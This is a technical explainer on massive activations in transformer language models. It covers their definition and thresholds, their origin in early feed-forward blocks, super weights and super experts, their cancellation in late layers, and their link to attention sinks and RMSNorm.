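# The origin of massive activations in language models, from pretraining to instruction tuning

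## What a massive activation is

A massive activation is a single number inside a transformer language model that is thousands of times larger than the numbers around it. Transformers, the neural networks behind today's chat assistants, compute millions of intermediate values as they process a text. In most of the models researchers have examined, a handful of these values, often fewer than ten, are far larger than all the others. They appear in the same few places and at nearly the same size whatever the text. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and found that setting just four of these numbers to zero can wreck a model with seven billion parameters.

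Massive activations make it harder to reduce the memory a model needs. A common way to save memory is to store intermediate values in 8 bits, which leaves about 127 steps on either side of zero. If those steps must cover values up to 2,622, the largest that Sun and colleagues list for LLaMA2-7B, each step is about 20 wide, and a typical value of 0.2 rounds to zero. Massive activations are also puzzling because nobody designs them into a model. They appear while the model learns from raw text, and chat assistants, which are trained further, have them too.

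### The parts of a transformer

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 4,096 entries in LLaMA2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023 and that much of the research on massive activations uses. The model's 32 layers then revise the vector one after another. A token's vector between two layers is its *hidden state*, and one coordinate of that vector is a *channel*.

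A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the input to layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is everything the layer computes. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Because it is a sum, a large number that one layer adds to a channel stays there until a later layer cancels it.

Each layer contains two blocks. The *attention block* moves information between tokens. From every hidden state it computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. The score between a token and an earlier one is the dot product of the later token's query and the earlier token's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' length. A function called softmax then turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ into weights,

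$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

and the weighted sum of the values is the result. A layer runs many of these attention heads side by side. The weights are positive and add up to one, so the whole of a token's attention must land somewhere, even when no earlier token holds anything useful. Language models also mask out later tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and it is the only token within reach of all the others.

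The *feed-forward block* processes each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length.

Most major models normalise the hidden state before it enters each block, an arrangement that goes by the name of pre-norm and that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, describe in detail for the Llama family. Those models use RMSNorm:

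$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2}$$

In this formula, $x$ is a token's hidden state, $d$ is the number of channels, and $g_i$ is the learned gain for channel $i$. The RMS (root mean square) measures the scale of the hidden state across all channels. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset.

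All the matrices and gains start as arbitrary numbers or simple defaults, and training sets them. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next token across a huge body of text, and an optimiser adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. The usual score is perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty per token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. The weights saved at the end of pretraining are the *base checkpoint*, which is good at continuing text and little else. *Instruction tuning* trains those weights further on requests paired with suitable answers, and developers often add a stage of training on human preferences or some other reward. The result is the *chat checkpoint*.

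### The definition, worked on LLaMA2-7B

In their 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of its hidden state. They call this definition loose. They use "hidden state" to mean all the activations at one layer, across every token and channel, so the median covers all tokens together.

At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the five largest activation magnitudes are 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157. The tenth largest is 46, the hundredth is 11, and the median is 0.2. The largest is about 13,000 times the median and the fourth about 2,400 times, but the fifth, at roughly 800 times, falls a little short of the 1,000-fold threshold. Four of the roughly 40,000 values are therefore massive activations.

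All four are in channels 1415 and 2533, out of 4,096, and occur at two tokens, the first one in the text and the first full stop or newline. A text with no full stop or newline has only two massive activations, both at the first token. The four magnitudes are consistent with this arrangement, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477. The ratio between the two channels seems to be the same at both tokens, though the values are much larger at one of them.

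RMSNorm keeps values this large from destabilizing the rest of the computation. Suppose one token's hidden state contains the two largest values and only small values elsewhere. Its RMS is then about 48, and dividing by it turns 2,622 into 55, 1,547 into 33, and a typical 0.2 into 0.004. The next block receives a vector with two sizeable entries and almost nothing in the other 4,094 channels, so its input retains very little of what the hidden state held about the word itself.

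Other models follow the same pattern with different coordinates. LLaMA2-13B has its massive activations in channels 2100 and 4743, at the first token only. Mixtral-8x7B has them in channels 2070 and 3398, at the first token, at punctuation, and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". Massive activations sometimes occur at more meaningful words, though. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found them at words like "polished" and "cold" in Falcon-7B and two Gemma-3 models.

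Whether a model shows massive activations can also depend on the *BOS token*, a special beginning-of-sequence token that some tokenisers place before the text. Sun and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, and when they added it for the LLaMA2 models, they found massive activations in the same channels and positions. In Gemma-7B, however, Owen and colleagues found massive activations only with the BOS token.

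### Where the threshold fails

The figures 100 and 1,000 have no theoretical basis and don't apply well across models. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) studied Pythia, a family of nine models from the research group EleutherAI with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The largest activation is about 3,200 times the median in the 12-billion model and 2,350 times in the 1.4-billion model. In Pythia-14M the ratio is only 83, and the largest value stays well below 100. Pythia-14M therefore has no massive activations under the definition, but a plot of its activations shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a few values in fixed channels that are far larger than the rest and persist across inputs.

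Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues therefore dropped both thresholds. They follow the largest activation at each layer, whatever its size, and track its ratio to the median. In McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, three of the same researchers narrow this down to one token. They find the *sink token* of each model, meaning the position with the largest activations (usually the first), and compute

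$$r = \frac{\max_c |x_c|}{\mathrm{median}_c |x_c|}$$

over the channels $c$ of that token's hidden state. The massive activation is then the largest channel at the sink token, in the layer where $r$ is highest.

Because every vector has a largest entry, this relaxed definition always identifies a "massive" activation, even in a model whose channels shade smoothly from large to small. McClendon and colleagues therefore also report *isolation*, the largest ratio between neighbouring channels when the channels at the sink token are sorted by magnitude. A value near 1 means the magnitudes form a continuum. In LLaMA2-13B, the two massive activations measure 1,264 and 781, and the next largest value anywhere in the layer is 51, so the gap at the first token is at least fifteenfold. Pythia-410M's isolation rose from near 1 at the start of training to about 17 at the end. Isolation stayed near 1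 in the 51-million-parameter models that McClendon and colleagues trained themselves, for a much shorter time.

Comparing $r$ at two points in training also requires care, because its denominator changes. McClendon and colleagues observed cases in which $r$ kept rising while the massive activation shrank, because the median in the denominator shrank faster.

Large models can fail the original test as well. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 24 recent open checkpoints, and 20 passed. Three of the four that failed are from the Qwen3.5 family, which has small activations throughout. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, peaks at 7,968 and fails only because the median within the peak token is 13.9, which gives a ratio of 574. But the 2026 paper took the median over that one token, whereas the 2024 paper took it over all tokens. The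 2026 paper also reports that the top tenth of activations starts at 1.37. If that figure covers the whole layer, as its small size suggests, the layer-wide median must be below 1.37, and the checkpoint would pass with a peak more than 5,000 times the median.

Chen and colleagues prefer to report the plain maximum, which ranges from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. This suits engineers, who need to know how large a number their hardware must hold. An *activation profile* is more useful for comparing two versions of one model, because a single yes or no, or a single maximum, is too coarse. The profile records which channels, tokens and layers carry the massive activations and how large each one is.

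### Outlier features and attention sinks

Massive activations are easy to confuse with *outlier features*, which are whole channels with fairly large values at many tokens. Tim Dettmers and colleagues described outlier features in 2022, defining them as channels with magnitudes above 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the tokens. In a text of 4,096 tokens, 6% is about 246 tokens, whereas a massive activation in LLaMA2-7B occurs at two.

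A channel could in principle meet both descriptions, with moderate values at hundreds of tokens and an enormous value at the first token. Sun and colleagues applied the Dettmers rule to 100 sequences and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B. None of them shared a channel with a massive activation, but the test covered only two models from one family.

An *attention sink* is a token that receives much of the attention of later tokens although it carries little relevant content. It appears in the softmax weights, whereas a massive activation appears in the hidden state. The two usually occur at the same token, so the term "sink token" covers both. However, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports training runs in which changing the normalisation removed most of the size of the massive activations but left the attention sinks in place.

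### What happens when researchers change the values

The massive activations of LLaMA2-7B are large and vary little between inputs. Over 100 sequences, the largest averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141, under 6% of the mean. The activation at a position of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is more than its mean. Newer models look similarly consistent. In Qwen3-4B, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the hidden state of the token with the massive activation points in nearly the same direction for inputs from very different tasks.

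To test whether a model uses these values, Sun and colleagues set them to zero only at the layer where they first appear, then let the remaining layers run as usual. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity on WikiText, a standard collection of articles, rose from 5.47 to infinity. Mean zero-shot accuracy (measured without worked examples) on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Guessing would earn about 40%, since three of the sets offer two possible answers and the other two mostly offer four. LLaMA2-13B collapsed as well, with perplexity rising from 4.88 to 5,729. As a control, they zeroed the same number of median-sized activations, and performance did not drop.

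Then they instead set the massive activations to their averages over a separate collection of text. Perplexity on WikiText stayed at 5.47, and accuracy was 68.94%.

Both results are needed to show that the values act like constants. The model collapses when the values are set to zero, so later layers depend on a large number being there. Replacing them with their average changes nothing, which means the model doesn't need any information carried by their variation from text to text. The values therefore serve as a bias, like the $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. Only their size is constant, however, because their position depends partly on the text, where the first full stop may come early or late.

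How far this extends to other models is a separate matter, and here the original claim was too strong. Owen and colleagues repeated both interventions on a wide range of models. These are some of their WikiText perplexities, with the BOS token in place:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,976.89 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
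| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

When the massive activations are set to zero, LLaMA-2-7B collapses again, and Mistral does even worse. GPT-2 and OPT-6.7B are barely affected. Owen and colleagues found no clear marker separating the fragile models from the robust ones, only a weak tendency for models to do worse if their activations rise abruptly in the early layers and then stay flat. The harmless cases also weaken the argument about constants. If a model works with zero in place of the massive activation, it should work with the average too, so the second test shows very little.

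The largest activations can matter in small models too, so small size does not explain the cases where removing them is harmless. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroed the six largest activations in Pythia-160M, a model about as small as GPT-2, and its accuracy fell from 41.21% to 21.09%. Zeroing six random activations barely changed accuracy (40.55%). This is a reason to prefer the relaxed definition for small models. Massive activations can fairly be called indispensable in the LLaMA2 models and Mistral, but not in OPT-6.7B.

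### Two senses of "origin"

The origin of a massive activation can mean the place in the network where it first appears. When a text enters LLaMA2-7B, the first token's hidden state contains nothing unusual, but a couple of layers later it contains a value above 2,000. You can find the block that produced this value by running the trained model and comparing the hidden states before and after each block. In this sense, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces the origin of massive activations to the feed-forward blocks of one or a few early layers, called *spike layers*.

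The same question can be about when in training massive activations appear. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues compared Pythia models at the start of pretraining (step 0), when the spike layer's weights are still random, and at the end (step 143,000). They found massive activations only at the end. Identifying when the activations first appeared requires checkpoints saved between those two steps.

A chat checkpoint computes its massive activations again each time it processes a text, in its own spike layer, but pretraining may have shaped the weights that produce them, and instruction tuning may have barely changed those weights. Finding the spike layer in a chat checkpoint therefore doesn't show which stage of training shaped that layer.

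## Where in the network they are produced

In most of the models researchers have traced, a feed-forward block near the start of the network produces the massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, this block is in the second of 32 layers, and the large values stay in the hidden state until a block near the end cancels them. Several groups have worked out parts of this process, mostly in Llama models, so their findings can be checked against each other.

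### The first token has only itself to attend to

Softmax over a single score gives a weight of exactly 1, whatever the score is. Each attention head therefore returns the first token's own value vector. Let $x$ be the first token's normalised hidden state, and let $W_V^{(h)}$ and $W_O^{(h)}$ be the matrices with which head $h$ computes values and returns its result to the residual stream. The attention block's output is then, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* points out,

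$$\mathrm{Attn}(x) = \sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)} x = W_{VO}\, x$$

A sum of matrices is a matrix, so the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map for the first token. The feed-forward block processes each token separately. The first token's hidden state at every layer is therefore a fixed function of its embedding. Two texts that begin with the same token have identical hidden states at that position, whatever follows.

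In Llama models, the first token differs from later ones only in that its attention output contains nothing from any other token. Position encoding adds no further difference. It rotates queries and keys, which affects the attention scores but not the values, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its single score always gives a weight of 1.

This explains why the same opening word always produces the same activations, but not why different opening words produce nearly the same massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested every vocabulary token in the first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven Llama and Qwen models tested. The same tokens rarely developed them later in a text. So the early layers move almost any embedding towards one particular direction if no context is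 mixed in. Most of the exceptions are rare characters whose embeddings are still close to their initial values, probably because training seldom updated them.

Lack of context isn't always enough to produce massive activations, though. *House of Cards* (Oh, Shin and Oh, 2024) reports that without a BOS token, Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop but not at the first token. With a BOS token in front, they occur at that token instead. If the BOS token comes after the first full stop, they occur at both. Llama-2 models, by contrast, have them at the first position but not at a BOS token placed elsewhere.

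Full stops and newlines need a separate explanation because, unlike the first token, they have earlier tokens to attend to. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* proposes that they behave like the first token, which can attend only to itself. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned gains of RMSNorm, so they are unusually large after normalisation, and in many early attention heads they then attend mostly to themselves. However, *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that first and later tokens reach their large values along different computational pathways, so the resemblance may be only approximate.

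### How a feed-forward block squares its input

Llama, Qwen and Mistral models use a *gated* feed-forward block. It has three matrices:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. In LLaMA2-7B, $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ each turn the 4,096 channels into 11,008 numbers. The block applies SiLU to the output of $W_{\text{gate}}$, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. It then multiplies the result by the output of $W_{\text{up}}$ to get the *intermediate state*, which $W_{\text{down}}$ turns back into 4,096 channels.

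The multiplication lets the block grow its input so steeply. If the gate input and up input for one entry of the intermediate state are both 2, SiLU turns the gate input into about 1.76, and the product is about 3.5. If both are 20, SiLU leaves the gate input almost unchanged, and the product is about 400. Making both inputs ten times larger therefore makes the product more than a hundred times larger. The sign of the gate input also matters, because at −20 the product is practically zero whatever the up input is.

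Both inputs are large at once when the relevant rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ respond to the same thing. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* reports that in LLaMA2-7B these rows are indeed nearly parallel. Suppose they both point along a unit vector $s$ and have lengths $a$ and $b$. The gate input is then $a(s\cdot x)$, the up input is $b(s\cdot x)$, and for a large positive gate input their product is $ab(s \cdot x)^2$. Adding up all the intermediate entries that feed output channel $k$ gives

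$$y_k \approx \lambda_k (s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $s$ and the token's normalised input. The number $\lambda_k$ depends only on the weights, and it is exceptionally large for the channels that carry massive activations. The number of channels, $d$, comes in because RMSNorm gives every token a length of $\sqrt{d}$ (the derivation moves the learned gains into the weight matrices).

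With $d = 4{,}096$, $(s\cdot x)^2$ averages 1 for a token that points in a random direction, but it is 1,024 for a token whose cosine with $s$ is 0.5. This is why a block that applies the same weights to every token can produce enormous values at one or two of them and ordinary values at the rest.

The formula also explains why the ratio between the two massive activations in LLaMA2-7B is nearly the same at the first token and at the full stop. All the affected channels have nearly the same $s$, so dividing one activation by the other cancels $(s\cdot x)^2$ and leaves a ratio of two fixed numbers.

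### From the intermediate state to a single weight

Oh and colleagues recorded the BOS token's values before and after each operation in the early layers of Llama-3-8B. The extreme values first appear in the intermediate state of the second layer, before that layer's $W_{\text{down}}$ writes to the hidden state.

They then took the five entries of the intermediate state with the largest values and called the rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ that produce them *massive weights*. These rows hold 40,960 numbers, or about 0.0005% of Llama-3-8B's parameters. They set these rows to zero in one test, and in the other they set the rest of both matrices to zero instead. Each cell below gives mean perplexity on three text collections, then mean accuracy on five tasks.

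| Model | Layer | Unchanged | Five rows zeroed | Only five rows kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 of 32 | 8.22 / 73.0% | 122.74 / 39.4% | 20.95 / 71.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 4 of 80 | 5.43 / 80.1% | 7,707.05 / 38.9% | 6.89 / 59.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 of 126 | 3.61 / 81.3% | 1,134.77 / 38.1% | 5.81 / 76.4% |

Losing five rows does far more damage than losing thousands of others. Oh and colleagues infer that pretraining concentrates its learning on the massive weights. I think the table supports a narrower claim, that one block in one layer contributes fairly little apart from producing the massive activations. Even that doesn't hold for every model, since Llama-3-70B loses about 20 points of accuracy when only the five rows remain.

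In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) narrowed the search to single entries of $W_{\text{down}}$. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ multiplies the $k$-th intermediate value and adds the result to channel $j$. If both the entry and the intermediate value are far larger than their neighbours, their product makes up most of what the block writes to that channel. A single prompt, run once, is enough to find such an entry, because a spike in the input of $W_{\text{down}}$ gives its column and a spike in the output gives its row.

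In LLaMA-7B, Yu and colleagues' search led to a single weight in the third layer, at row 3968, column 7003, which they call a *super weight*. When they set it to zero, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and mean accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1% to 35.1%. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the altered model's first choice is "the", at 9.0%. When they instead zeroed the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

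A later replication, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026), zeroed the weights at the published coordinates in five models, and all five broke down. Removing weights chosen only for their large size had no effect in the two models where this was tested.

The super weight does not produce the massive activation alone. Zeroing it in LLaMA-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%, so other weights must supply the remaining quarter. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) replaced the matrix that contains the super weight in LLaMA2-7B with increasingly detailed approximations, and found that recovering the super weight was necessary but not sufficient to recover the large activations.

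The massive activation accounts for only part of the super weight's importance. When Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation, accuracy recovered only to about 50%, regaining about 42% of what was lost. The super weight feeds the same channel at every token, and restoring one large value leaves the other tokens without its contribution. Using the collapse after zeroing a super weight to measure how much the model needs the massive activation would therefore give an overestimate.

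### What makes the block respond to one token

The weights of the spike layer are the same for every token, so its input must determine which token gets the large values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* looks in the RMSNorm just before the feed-forward block for what distinguishes that token's input. Its main example is Qwen3-4B, where the massive activations emerge at layer 7.

RMSNorm brings all tokens to the same scale and then multiplies each channel by its learned gain, so tokens whose large values fall on high-gain channels come out larger. For example, if four channels have gains of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the tokens (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) both start with an RMS of 1, but the first becomes (8, 0, 0, 0) while the second is unchanged. The first is now four times as long as the second, and a block that squares its input can turn this into a sixteenfold difference.

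Similarly, in Qwen3-4B, RMSNorm enlarges the first token about as much as the others before layer 7, but much more at layer 7, where a greater share of that token's output is also in high-gain channels. The feed-forward block's amplification of the first token peaks in the same layer. These measurements show only that the two effects coincide, but the paper also examined the two components separately and concluded that the feed-forward block generates the massive activations while RMSNorm regulates their size.

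Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger for massive activations to a single input channel. They fed sequences of five random tokens to LLaMA-3.2-1B, whose spike layer is the second. In one example, channel 894 of the first token's normalised input was 8.8, and every other channel was below 2 in magnitude. The other four tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in channel 894, and none developed massive activations.

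To test whether channel 894 causes the effect, researchers gave the feed-forward block inputs made of random numbers. The block produced massive activations when they swapped the largest number into channel 894, but not when they swapped it into channel 0 or channel 1742. Larger numbers in channel 894 also produced larger outputs, from about 40 up to about 400.

The algebra resembles the earlier derivation. Let $c$ be the value of input channel $i$. As $c$ grows, the output approaches

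$$y \approx c^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j, \qquad \alpha_j = \begin{cases} W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\, W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\, \lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)} \rVert & \text{if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\omega_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W_{\text{down}}$, scaled to length 1. For channel 894, one column accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared $\alpha_j$. That column already has the shape of the massive activations, with a few large entries and thousands of small ones, so the block in effect copies it into the residual stream and multiplies it by a large number. In some models the channel has to be strongly negative instead, because a negative input and a negative gate weight also give a positive gate input.

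One of Mao and colleagues' own experiments complicates the idea of a single switch. They overwrote channel 894 of the first token with different values and measured how much attention the token received in the next layer. At the channel's original value of 8.8, the token received 89% of the attention on average. That share stayed almost the same for every value down to −2.5, including zero, and dropped to about 46% only at −7.5 and below.

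When the value is zero, however, the $c^2$ term vanishes, and other tokens with values near zero in this channel have no massive activations. Either the first token's remaining channels can still trigger the block, or the attention sink survives without the massive activations. The paper shows the activations only for +25, where they are present, and −25, where they are gone. A large value in channel 894 is therefore sufficient to produce massive activations, and a strongly negative one prevents them, but the paper does not show whether a large value is necessary.

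### How far the accounts agree

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in channels 1415 and 2533. Yu and colleagues list one super weight, at row 2533 and column 7890 of $W_{\text{down}}$ in the second layer. Mao and colleagues identify input channel 310 as the trigger in the same layer, and columns 7890 and 10411 of $W_{\text{down}}$ as dominating the output. The two groups thus identified column 7890 using different methods. Together, their results describe a path in which a large value in input channel 310 drives intermediate entries 7890 and 10411, which $W_{\text{down}}$ passes on to channels 1415 and 2533.

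Massive weights, super weights and the gating channel are thus mostly names for successive parts of the same path. The direction $s$ and the gating channel are also compatible descriptions if $s$ lies largely along one channel. The remaining disagreements are about how widely each description applies.

The derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* assumes that SiLU leaves the sink token's gate inputs almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues checked this in six models by comparing the gate vector before and after SiLU. In LLaMA2-7B, the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.97, and SiLU shrinks the vector to 0.81 times its original length. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures are 0.23 and 0.16, so SiLU removes most of the vector. Of the six models, the assumption roughly holds only for LLaMA2-7B. Both derivations retain the squaring, but the one that leaves out closed gates is safer for other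 models.

Massive activations commonly emerge in a single layer, but a few layers can contribute. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that model families generally have one emergence layer. But *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* finds two writing blocks in Qwen2.5-7B, in the fourth and fifth layers, and Yu and colleagues list super weights in the fourth and eleventh layers of LLaMA-30B.

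Massive activations can also form without the gate. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different blocks in place of the gated one. The largest activation was 3,818 in the gated baseline and 3,369 in an older design without a gate, which applies a nonlinear function called GELU between two matrices. It was 688 with a single linear layer and 637 with extra attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks, and in these two models the large values built up gradually over many layers. Quadratic amplification explains how gated models produce massive activations so abruptly, but other architectures can produce them in other ways.

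### Mixture-of-experts models

A *mixture-of-experts* model replaces the single feed-forward block in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token, and the layer adds up their outputs. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) found that very few of the experts produce the massive activations.

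Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and three of them produce its massive activations. Layers 1, 2 and 3 contain one each (numbers 68, 92 and 82, in that order), and each adds to the previous one's output. Their largest outputs are 744, 540 and 430, while the next largest in the model is 63.5. Switching off one of the three removed its contribution, and switching off all three eliminated the massive activations.

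Su and colleagues call these *super experts* and found them in other models too. The table shows the effects of removing them. The accuracies for DeepSeek-R1 come from harder reasoning tests than the others.

| Model | Experts removed | Mean accuracy | WikiText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22% → 55.00% | 8.70 → 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27% → 43.90% | 6.31 → 10.75 |
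| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84% → 49.38% | 3.84 → 6.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64% → 1.81% | 3.33 → 5.18 |

Removing randomly chosen experts changed mean accuracy by less than 0.2 points in every model. When the experts that produce massive activations were removed from DeepSeek-R1, perplexity rose only modestly, but the model could no longer solve any problem from the AIME mathematics competition, so perplexity can badly understate the damage. As with super weights, removing a whole expert also removes whatever else it computes, so some of the losses in the table may not come from the missing massive activations.

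For massive activations to arise in mixture-of-experts models, the router has to send the sink token to the right expert. Oh and colleagues found that in the second layer of Mixtral-8x7B, where the massive activations arise, the router gives almost all its weight for the BOS token to expert 4. Su and colleagues name expert 3 in layer 1, which is apparently the same expert with layers and experts counted from 0. They also report that each model's super experts are the same in its base and chat versions.

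### Through the middle layers and out again

After the spike layer writes the large values, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers almost unchanged. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, the middle layers' contributions to the affected channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. When Fahradyan and colleagues removed the residual connections from a network, massive activations still emerged in the early layers, but they largely stopped spreading to later ones.

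Near the end, one or more blocks write values of about the same size and the opposite sign, and the sum returns to normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* locates the blocks at both ends of the process:

| Model | Layers | Written by | Cancelled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | feed-forward, layer 2 | feed-forward, layer 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | feed-forward, layer 4 | feed-forward, layer 39; attention, layer 40 |
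| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | feed-forward, layers 4 and 5 | feed-forward, layer 27; attention, layer 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | feed-forward, layer 7 | feed-forward, layers 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | feed-forward, layer 7 | attention, layer 40 |

In these models, feed-forward blocks always write the massive activations, whereas attention blocks sometimes cancel them. In LLaMA2-7B, the cancelling block has the same kind of high-gain weights as the spike layer. Normalisation turns every token with massive activations into nearly the same vector, so a fixed response is enough to cancel them.

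Wang and colleagues describe the cancellation by approximating a layer as a matrix. If the sink token's hidden state lies along an eigenvector of that matrix with a negative eigenvalue, the layer's output points in the opposite direction to the hidden state, and adding it to the residual stream abruptly shrinks the state.

Without this step, the large values would reach the last RMSNorm, just before the model predicts the next token. Normalisation would then shrink the other channels to almost nothing, and the model would have to predict the second token of a text with very little information about the first.

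## Whether attention needs them

A model with massive activations has to produce them near the start of the network and cancel them near the end, and pretraining must have some reason to build both steps. In 2024, Sun and colleagues proposed that attention is the reason. With some additions from later work, the argument goes like this:

1. Softmax weights add up to one, so an attention head always hands out its full weight.
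2. Often no token within reach holds anything relevant to the head, so the weight needs a harmless place to go.
3. A token makes a good place if its state is the same in every text and unlike that of other tokens, because training can then tune the head's queries to match its key.
4. Massive activations give a token such a state.

Experiments support the first three claims fairly well. The last one is true of most current models, but only because of how they normalise the hidden state. With a different normalisation, models still form attention sinks, but their activations are far smaller.

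### Heads that mostly do nothing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) examines a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the BOS token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the BOS token has the shortest, so the head adds a lot to the residual stream after an apostrophe and almost nothing elsewhere.

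However, this head is in the first layer, where attention runs before any feed-forward block, so it can't depend on massive activations from one. The BOS token's embedding must be distinctive enough by itself.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found that in later layers of LLaMA3-8B, the first token, which is the attention sink, has much shorter keys and values than other tokens despite its huge hidden state. An attention score is proportional to $\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between query and key. The first token scores highly because this angle is small, which more than makes up for its short key. Its short value vector then keeps the head's output small, as in Gemma.

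A sink token doesn't need a very high score to receive most of the attention. In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on the two tokens with massive activations from layer 3 onwards, directly after the spike layer. Sun and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative there, while scores for these two sink tokens are slightly positive. Softmax exponentiates the scores, which magnifies the difference. If 50 ordinary tokens each have a score of −5 and one sink token has a score of 1, the sink token gets 89% of the attention.

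### How RMSNorm makes the state constant

Suppose a hidden state has very large values $M$ and $m$ in two channels and small values $x_i$ in all the others. Leaving out the learned gains, which are the same for every token, RMSNorm gives

$$\frac{M}{\mathrm{RMS}} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{M^2+m^2}}, \qquad \frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}} \approx \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{M^2+m^2}}$$

The left expression depends only on the ratio between $M$ and $m$, while the right one goes to zero as $M$ and $m$ grow.

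This is why RMSNorm gives the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B nearly the same vector as the first token. The full stop's massive activations, 802 and 477, are less than a third as large as the first token's, but RMSNorm scales both pairs to about 55 and 33. It reduces a typical activation of 0.2 at the full stop to 0.014.

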